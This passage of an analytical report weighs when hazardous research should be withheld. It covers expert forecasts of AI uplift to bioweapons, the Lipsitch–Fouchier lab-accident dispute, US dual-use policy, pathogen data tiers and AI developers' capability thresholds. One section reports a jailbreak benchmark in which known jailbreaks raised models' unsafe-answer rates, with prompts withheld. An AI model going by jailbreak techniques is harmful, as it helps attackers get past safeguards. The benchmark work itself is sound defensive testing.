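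After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts of an outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable because novices' laboratory skill is only one factor in the risk. The median forecast rose to 0.7% when respondents considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, so they thought a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk.

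A quarter of respondents originally put the annual risk at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately gave a median of 0.18%, close to the median for everyone else. The range narrowed in the second survey, after respondents had seen the results and one another's forecasts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may have moved towards the group without learning anything about epidemics.

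Nobody can score these forecasts soon enough for the results to be useful. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, there would be a 74% chance of no such epidemic in a century. At 1% a year the chance would be 37%, and at 0.005% it would be 99.5%. A century without an epidemic would therefore be some evidence against the 1% forecast but would hardly distinguish between the other two. Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that skill at forecasting carries over to technical questions about AI.

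Anyone can check whether different forecasts are consistent. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites a 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom that put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than a billion people before 2100 at 10%, or about 0.11% a year. If that figure and the 0.3% were both right, more than a third of human-caused epidemics that killed over 100,000 people would kill over a billion. Such a high share is hard to believe, even for a risk with a heavy tail. The two groups surveyed probably disagree about the risk, and a team that saw only one of the surveys could easily miss this.

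### Two estimates that differ by a factor of 40 million

Experts can draw very different conclusions from the same accident records, even though such records look like firmer evidence than opinions. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the danger of experiments like those in the H5N1 bird flu papers. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% for one laboratory working for one year. In published models, the chance that such an infection would spread widely ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

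They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. Their result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (They give the lowest death toll for a pandemic as 2 million, apparently by mistake. Their inputs multiply to about 17 million, which is also roughly what the figure of 2,000 requires.)

Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 studies, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same records and concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed almost every step.

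| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, and only his ten staff | 14 | No recorded infections doesn't mean no risk, and some people with access rarely enter the laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinating staff | 3 | The recorded accident rate already reflects vaccination for many diseases |
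| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The recorded rate often reflects treatment too, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| Less virus spread by treated staff | 100 | Five to eight is more realistic, even if everything works |
| Quarantine | 100 | It fails if nobody notices the infection |
| A less contagious virus | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could spread between people |

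Together these adjustments reduce the risk by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew how much the cabinets and training helped and that he had assumed a factor of 10. But the two factors of 100 matter far more, because without them the adjustments would reduce the risk by a factor of about 4,000.

The first objection in the table is statistical. When an event hasn't happened in n laboratory-years, the data are still compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that is 0.15%, not much below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

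A more serious weakness is that multiplying the factors assumes the safeguards fail independently. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. A mistake like that defeats the cabinets, the vaccinations and the quarantine together, because the people who receive the material don't know they need protection. If the safeguards had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing together, and the risk in that case were 0.1% a year, the overall risk would be about one in a million a year, some 33,000 times Fouchier's highest figure.

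Other estimates are much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, cites two studies of the chance that an infection will spread widely once it reaches the community. One puts it at 5% to 15%, the other at 1% to 30%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidents in this kind of research in the United States have a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance of causing a global pandemic. That range covers all such American research, so it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, but a much higher risk than the estimate of 33 billion years implies.

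#### What the two estimates imply for publication

Both estimates concern accidents during experiments, but publication can add to that risk by leading other laboratories to repeat the work. Suppose a paper on a modified virus would save 50 lives and lead one more laboratory to work on the virus for a year. If the virus would spread and kill among people as feared, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths from that extra year of work. Publishing would then save more lives than it cost only if the probability that the virus is this dangerous is below 2.5% on the low estimate, or below 0.0036% on the high one. Fouchier's figures imply at most 0.04 expected deaths, even if a pandemic would kill 1.4 billion people, so the team should publish even if it is certain that the virus is dangerous.

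Even if Fouchier's figure were correct, it would not suit this decision because it describes his own laboratory, which has sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff. Readers of the paper may work somewhere without them. Fouchier supported restarting the research only in laboratories with comparable precautions.

Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would reduce the benefit too. They considered a case in which only a quarter of the modified viruses were dangerous to people. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high. But at least three out of four warnings based on the experiments would point health officials to the wrong strain. So a team that doubts an animal test can't lower its estimate of the harm and leave the benefit at 50 lives.

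None of these figures includes deliberate misuse of the published method. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted experts to estimate that risk and complained that many scientists dismiss it without considering it. *Gain-of-Function Research* explains that the risk is hard to estimate because it depends on the unpredictable actions of people who want to do harm. Gryphon judged misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. If that were true of this paper, H would double and the thresholds would halve, which is a small change compared with the disagreement over accident risk.

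### What a risk model can support

Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that more detailed models would help when the data are so poor, because extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. They preferred to combine several rough sources and aim for an estimate within a factor of ten or so. Most current risk models, including Fouchier's, assume that their inputs are independent. This assumption is rarely justified for AI, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others.

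Models also tend to omit some routes to harm because a team can analyse only a few, so the total risk they estimate is often a lower bound. That may be enough to compare two safeguards, but showing that publication is safe requires an upper bound. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions, partly because the same safeguard may reduce the risk most in all of them, even if their estimates of that risk differ.

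Some researchers now ask language models to play the part of experts, who are scarce and expensive. This makes it easy to repeat an estimate under many assumptions. But using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular, and there are too few real outcomes to check the estimates against. Matching human experts wouldn't show that the estimates are accurate either, given how much those experts disagree.

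### What AI researchers think about publication

Forecasts can inform H, but they don't show what researchers are prepared to withhold. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of it.

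Of those who responded, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The question defined this as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing. It didn't mention a power to block papers, or how probable a harm would have to be to justify blocking one. While 84% said that a high-level description of the methods must be shared every time, only 22% said this about the trained model. Many were therefore open to withholding the model, which is the part of a project that most helps people who can't build their own.

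The low response rate limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the survey. If 59% of 524 respondents agreed, they make up only about 10% of everyone contacted, and those who didn't respond may think differently. Zhang and colleagues found no worrying signs of bias, although respondents were more likely to be academics and had somewhat less influential publication records than non-respondents. Surveys of AI researchers often have even lower response rates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), on a different subject, got answers from 6.2% of the researchers it invited.

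There seems to be no newer survey of AI researchers' views on publication norms, and the models people worried about in 2019 were far weaker than today's. So the 59% figure is better evidence that review was already respectable in 2019 than of what researchers would accept now.

### From a forecast to a threshold

Suppose the vaccine laboratory takes its chance of misuse from Parry and colleagues' first survey. It assumes that a hazardous model would double the annual risk of an outbreak for one year, about what the respondents expected from a fivefold uplift. The added risk then equals the baseline forecast. The benefit is still 50 lives. The survey asked only about outbreaks above a minimum size, so the laboratory also has to guess the average death toll.

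| Forecast of the annual risk | Break-even probability if 100,000 die | If 1 million die | If 10 million die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | None: publish even if certain of the hazard | 100% | 10% |
| 0.3% (median) | 17% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 1% (upper quartile) | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The thresholds in the middle column range from 100% to 0.5%, and half of the forecasters fall outside that range. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the trial, which would raise the threshold only from 1.7% to 2.5%.

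The calculation requires the mean forecast rather than the median, as it does for the laboratory's own range of hazard probabilities. If one forecaster in 20 put the annual risk at 10%, those answers alone would add 0.5 percentage points to the mean, which is more than the whole median. Real surveys can be this skewed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. However, a few careless answers can dominate the mean, so a team should ask the people with the highest forecasts for their reasons before deciding whether to include those forecasts.

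Even such a wide range can help the laboratory choose between full publication and managed access, which keeps 70% of the benefit and 10% of the harm. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is hazardous, and expects that an outbreak would kill a million people. If the 0.005% forecast is right, full publication saves about 15 more lives than managed access. If the 1% forecast is right, managed access saves 75 more lives than full publication. If these are the only two possibilities, the laboratory should publish in full only when it is more than about 84% sure of the lower forecast.

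## What written rules require before a result is withheld

A laboratory that follows a written rule seldom has to set its own threshold, because whoever wrote the rule has already decided which results call for caution. But even a detailed rule can leave unclear how sure anyone must be that it covers a result, or whether a possible pandemic calls for less certainty than a possible fraud.

### "Reasonably anticipated" in US biology policy

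The US government issued its first general policy on dual-use biology in March 2012, the same week its advisory board voted to let the bird flu papers appear. The policy applied to federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, if the work could reasonably be expected to produce knowledge or materials that someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture or national security. If the funding agency couldn't find another way to reduce the risk, it could classify the research, stop funding it or ask the researchers to redact their paper. A companion policy in 2014 made universities and other research institutions responsible for the first review.

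Much depended on the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which the government defined in a 2024 policy meant to replace the two earlier ones. An outcome is reasonably anticipated if experts in the field would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. They needn't be confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes outcomes they consider technically possible and highly unlikely.

Excluding highly unlikely hazards is a problem when the possible harm is gravest. The vaccine laboratory's break-even probability was 1 in 4,000 when the worst outcome was 100 million deaths. A 1-in-1,000 hazard is four times that threshold, but most experts would probably call it highly unlikely, so the test would not support withholding the result. The threshold was 25% when the worst outcome was 100,000 deaths, and there the laboratory might use the same test to withhold results it should publish.

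The 2024 policy treated research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential as a separate category, which needed approval from a federal department as well as from the researcher's institution. But reviewers applied the same test of likelihood in both categories, so a graver danger added reviewers without lowering the probability required for review.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, also criticize such policies for asking people who often aren't experts in the relevant risk to apply a vague standard. Similar projects may therefore get different answers. They add that the policies bind only institutions that take government money, although companies do a great deal of research on pathogens and biological models.

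On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy. The order covers certain kinds of work that "could result in significant societal consequences". Taken literally, "could" covers much more work than the 2024 policy's "reasonably anticipated", because almost any experiment on a pathogen could have such consequences. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, so researchers had to guess which experiments officials would treat as covered.

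### Tiers for pathogen data and biological models

Some newer proposals would control the data that AI models learn from. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels. The companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues defines each level by what an AI system could learn from the data.

| Level | What an AI system could learn | Main access control |
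|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Proof of the user's identity |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
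| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Screening before access |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their own programs on the data inside a secure computing environment, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Hospitals and health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

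The proposal relies on evidence that leaving data out of training limits what a model can do. Like Evo 2, the protein model ESM3 did worse on virus-related tests when its developers left virus data out of its training. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their tiers may be wrong in places. They assume that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, but some models already use sequences to predict how well a virus will do. If such models keep improving, the lower tiers would need stricter controls.

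Every restricted level applies to data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model the properties in question, a phrase the same paper criticises in US policy. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to replace that phrase with specific rules about virus families, types of data and quantities. A researcher would then only have to check a list. Someone would still have to decide how likely a danger must be for an item to go on the list, but experts could do so once, in public, and while no finished paper is under review.

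Restricting pathogen data during an epidemic could cause deaths by delaying the response. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the early days of the outbreak. The proposal would exempt data about pathogens that are causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. But scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on about 10 January 2020, and the World Health Organization didn't declare an international emergency until 30 January. An exemption that depended on that declaration would have come almost three weeks late. An exemption that any national health agency could trigger would work better.

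Carter and Butchello (2026) propose four risk levels for biological models in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, after interviewing developers and biosecurity experts. Under their proposal, only tools at the lowest level, which have very little capability for misuse, should be fully open. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a program that predicts how proteins interact would be at the lowest level, and a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against laboratory data would be at the highest. Checks on users range from none to requiring documents about the specific project and oversight by the user's institution.

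The required checks also depend on how the developer releases the model. A developer who keeps it on a server can apply the checks of a lower risk level. The multiplier for release methods in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* follows the same logic. Carter and Butchello also point out that publishing the code and training data while withholding the weights protects a model only if retraining it is too expensive for an attacker.

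Under this scheme, developers who want to publish a model's weights must justify placing the model at the lowest level. This reverses the burden of proof in biology, where researchers usually share their tools, and it may be hard to enforce. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* reports, from its author's experience on promotion committees, that it took years to persuade them to give credit for open-source software. Most committees still wouldn't count a restricted release as a comparable achievement, and someone has to pay to keep the server running. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. This would address the cost but not the lack of credit from promotion committees.

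### Judging by the worst realistic harm

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, had to decide in October 2026 how much to publish about the weaknesses of particular models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) reports tests of eight models with downloadable weights, in which known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from about 11% to about 19%. A table identifying the model that failed most often on questions about weapons would help that model's developer, but it would also show attackers which model to download.

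Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. For each type of harm they considered how severe, widespread and reversible it would be, whether the content had any lawful use, whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials, and how skilled those attackers would probably be. They published results about weapons only as an average across all eight models and don't expect to publish more detail than that. They also withheld the attack prompts and the code, though authorised auditors can examine them.

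MLCommons looked equally hard at results about child sexual exploitation but reached a different conclusion. Child-safety experts said that organisations working against such abuse would benefit from knowing how each model performed. MLCommons therefore expects to publish those results once it can give margins of error. Its automated grader still makes too many mistakes for that, so this time it withheld the results for individual models on every type of harm. A false claim that a particular model helps people build weapons could do damage even if it gave attackers nothing they could use.

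The word "realistic" implies a judgement about probability, since someone has to decide which harms are too far-fetched to count. Judging by the worst case can also greatly exaggerate the danger. In the earlier example with a tail exponent of 1, the mean loss was 15,900 deaths and the worst was 8 billion, so using the worst case as the severity would lower the threshold by a factor of about 500,000. This matters less to MLCommons because averaging the weapons results removed little useful information. Readers still learned that jailbreaks work and which kinds work best. A laboratory that had to withhold a vaccine tool would need a better estimate of the harm.

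### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

AI developers' own rules mostly refer to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes to such harm, and it also needs safeguards during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

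OpenAI has applied these levels before it was sure that a model had reached them. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

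Anthropic reasoned similarly about weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't clearly rule it out, so it applied the safeguards.

This standard places the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't specify how much proof is enough. Suppose a developer wants to rule out that its model doubles a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task. The pooled results of the 2025 trial described earlier left roughly a 13% chance of an effect that large. That would be enough to rule out a doubling for a developer that required 80% confidence, but not for one that required 95%. Both could truthfully promise to apply safeguards to any capability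 they "cannot rule out".

How demanding the test should be also depends on what happens after a failure. If failure leads to filters and vetted access, a demanding standard makes sense because managed access gives up relatively little. In the vaccine example, managed access was better than full publication when the hazard probability was above 0.83%. Permanent secrecy would need much stronger grounds, since withholding was best only above 17.5%. A developer should therefore state both how confident it has to be and what it will do if it isn't.

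How a threshold words the capability can matter just as much. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model hadn't reached its next weapons threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgments may have been right, but people who heard only that the model was below the threshold wouldn't have known it could help such attackers.

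Both companies' rules also depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and doesn't add meaningfully to the risk. According to Semafor, Anthropic's policy of February 2026 dropped an earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. These provisions are defensible if a rival would cause the same harm anyway, but they can also lead to the problem Shevlane and Dafoe describe, in which each developer uses the others' behaviour to justify its own.

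### Using acceptable risk to set capability thresholds

A capability threshold is only a proxy for the risk of harm, which is what people care about. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI consider whether developers should use limits on risk instead. A *risk threshold* might require that the probability of a given amount of damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points.

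Other industries already use such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing shouldn't exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

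Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in doing the same for AI. A company that sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. It can also compare different dangers on the same scale, whereas separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may allow far more risk in one area than in the other. Koessler and colleagues found that companies tended to ask whether a capability *could* cause a catastrophe but neglect how likely one was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example when the people who would misuse a model can't get access to it.

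They object to relying on risk thresholds alone mainly because nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents, and companies and governments each hold only part of the relevant information. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. The company could have different assessors estimate the separate steps that lead to harm, so that nobody could easily skew the overall estimate.

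They therefore recommend using a risk threshold mainly to help set the capability threshold. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a model could lead to harm, works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and chooses safeguards that would bring the risk back down. When the company later tests a model, it compares the result with the capability threshold, because capability is much easier to measure than risk.

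Suppose the vaccine laboratory accepts an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic. If that chance starts at 0.3%, the median expert forecast, and rises in proportion to attackers' success, the laboratory's capability threshold is a model that increases their success by a third. If the laboratory accepted an increase of only 1 in 100,000, the threshold would be an increase in attackers' success of about 0.3%, which no feasible trial could detect. Forecasters' estimates of the initial chance also differed by a factor of 200 or more. These difficulties support Koessler and colleagues' view that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them.

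Copying a limit from another industry wouldn't solve the problem either. The acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and country. If the vaccine model is hazardous, publishing it adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic. Even ignoring the epidemic's much larger death toll, the laboratory could publish only if the hazard probability was below 0.05% under the most lenient limit, or below 1 in 200 million under the strictest. The break-even probability was higher, at 2.5%, because that calculation counted the 50 lives the model would save. Koessler and colleagues accept that larger benefits justify looser limits, but few regulators seem to have weighed the two systematically.

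The total risk a rule allows also depends on how much each limit covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards in a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which hardly changed the total. But if an AI company divided biological risk into 30 scenarios and applied its old limit for the whole category to each one, it would increase the total risk allowed thirtyfold.

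### How the rules compare with the theory

Under the theory in earlier sections, the threshold depends on the probability and severity of harm and on the benefit of publishing. The written rules cover some of these factors much more than others.

| Rule | Trigger | How sure someone has to be | What changes as severity rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of 2024 | Research that someone could misuse | Experts expect the outcome with non-trivial likelihood | A federal department joins the review |
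| Biosecurity Data Levels | Data that could teach a model dangerous properties of viruses | Experts reasonably anticipate it | Access controls get stricter |
| Carter and Butchello | A model's capability for misuse | Assessors judge its risk level | Checks on users get stricter |
| Maple and colleagues | The worst harm from a disclosure | The harm is realistic | Published results get less detailed |
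| OpenAI's framework | A dangerous capability | The company can't rule it out | Safeguards start before release |

None of these triggers is a numerical probability. Severity mostly determines how strict the controls are, while the required confidence stays roughly the same. Such rules can still produce decisions similar to those the theory recommends. Suppose the vaccine laboratory thinks there is a 0.5% chance that its model is hazardous. If the worst outcome is one million deaths, full publication is best. At 10 million deaths, managed access is best, and at 100 million the laboratory should withhold the model. A tiered rule with a fixed confidence requirement would reproduce this pattern, as long as a 0.5% chance was enough to trigger it. That chance would probably meet a "cannot rule out" standard but not a "reasonably anticipated" one.

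Few of the triggers for withholding a result include the benefit of publishing it. People who write rules often account for it afterwards, through an exemption for outbreaks or advice from outside experts. This works when the benefit is obvious, as in an epidemic, but less well for a tool that might save lives in ten years, because nobody asks for an exemption on behalf of future patients.

### Secrecy that suits the company

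A company that withholds a result for safety often benefits commercially too. OpenAI omitted GPT-4's size, training data and methods from its 2023 report on the model, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Readers could not tell how much each reason had contributed.

Little is public about how laboratories review papers before publication. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made its review stricter and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Staff described this mainly as a way to protect the company's lead. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. In 2018 MIRI went furthest and kept most new results secret unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. It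 required that case whatever the probability of harm, though it thought the possible harm included human extinction.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021. The paper asked researchers to write about the possible harms of their work, laboratory leaders to review those harms earlier and praise staff who point them out, and conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers. This advice could make researchers notice a danger, but it didn't include a level of risk at which anyone should withhold a paper, so two laboratories could follow it and reach opposite decisions.

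Navaie sets out a more formal procedure, partly to stop claims that information is dangerous from becoming "a cover for selective opacity". Each time researchers want to withhold something, a committee would meet, including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert. They would record who might misuse the material and how, how plausible and serious the harm is, whether redaction or managed access would be enough, what level of disclosure they chose, and when they will reconsider. If any of these is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. Unlike most of the other rules, which require researchers to justify publishing, this procedure requires them to justify secrecy.

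The committee's members would sign a public log entry giving the type of material withheld and the date for reconsidering the decision. Anyone could challenge it, and a new committee would then review it, with at least half its members new to the case. For research that companies or governments use to justify releasing a model, Navaie wants a standing body with recorded minutes.

This would make it much harder to withhold a result quietly for commercial reasons, but it has weaknesses. A company's internal safety team can replace the outside expert when the relevant knowledge is proprietary, although claims to have reduced catastrophic risk would still need a named outside reviewer. The log would also draw attention to what is hidden, as Gidney warned about announcing secret results. The committee could reduce that problem by describing the material in very general terms, but this would make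 the entry harder to challenge.

### Who can overrule a refusal

Restrictions also give power to whoever decides on access. The US National Institutes of Health already controls access to people's genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that its committees can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some refusals seem arbitrary or intended to block unpopular research, and appealing is difficult or impossible. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. They also don't want the agency that funds the research to run the system, because it may be too close to the researchers to judge the risks objectively.

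A government could instead review papers itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists this among 28 ways to enforce an international ban on research towards superintelligence. Researchers in controlled fields would send their results to an inspection body before publishing them. The paper cites two American precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, however unlikely anyone is to misuse it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of patent applications that threaten national security.

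Patent law allows a review on weak suspicion but requires more to impose secrecy, a useful distinction that most AI rules lack. The patent office refers an application for a private invention to defence agencies if publication *might* harm national security, but it imposes secrecy only if an agency concludes that publication *would* do so. The secrecy order lasts a year unless the government renews it, and the inventor can appeal and claim compensation. A laboratory or journal could similarly let any worried colleague start a review of a paper but require much better evidence to withhold it.

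Scher warns that governments could misuse powers like these to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Independent members on the review body and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but outsiders can't easily judge whether a secret decision was correct. Each year, someone with full access to the files and no stake in the outcome could reopen a sample of old refusals and publish how many still seemed justified.
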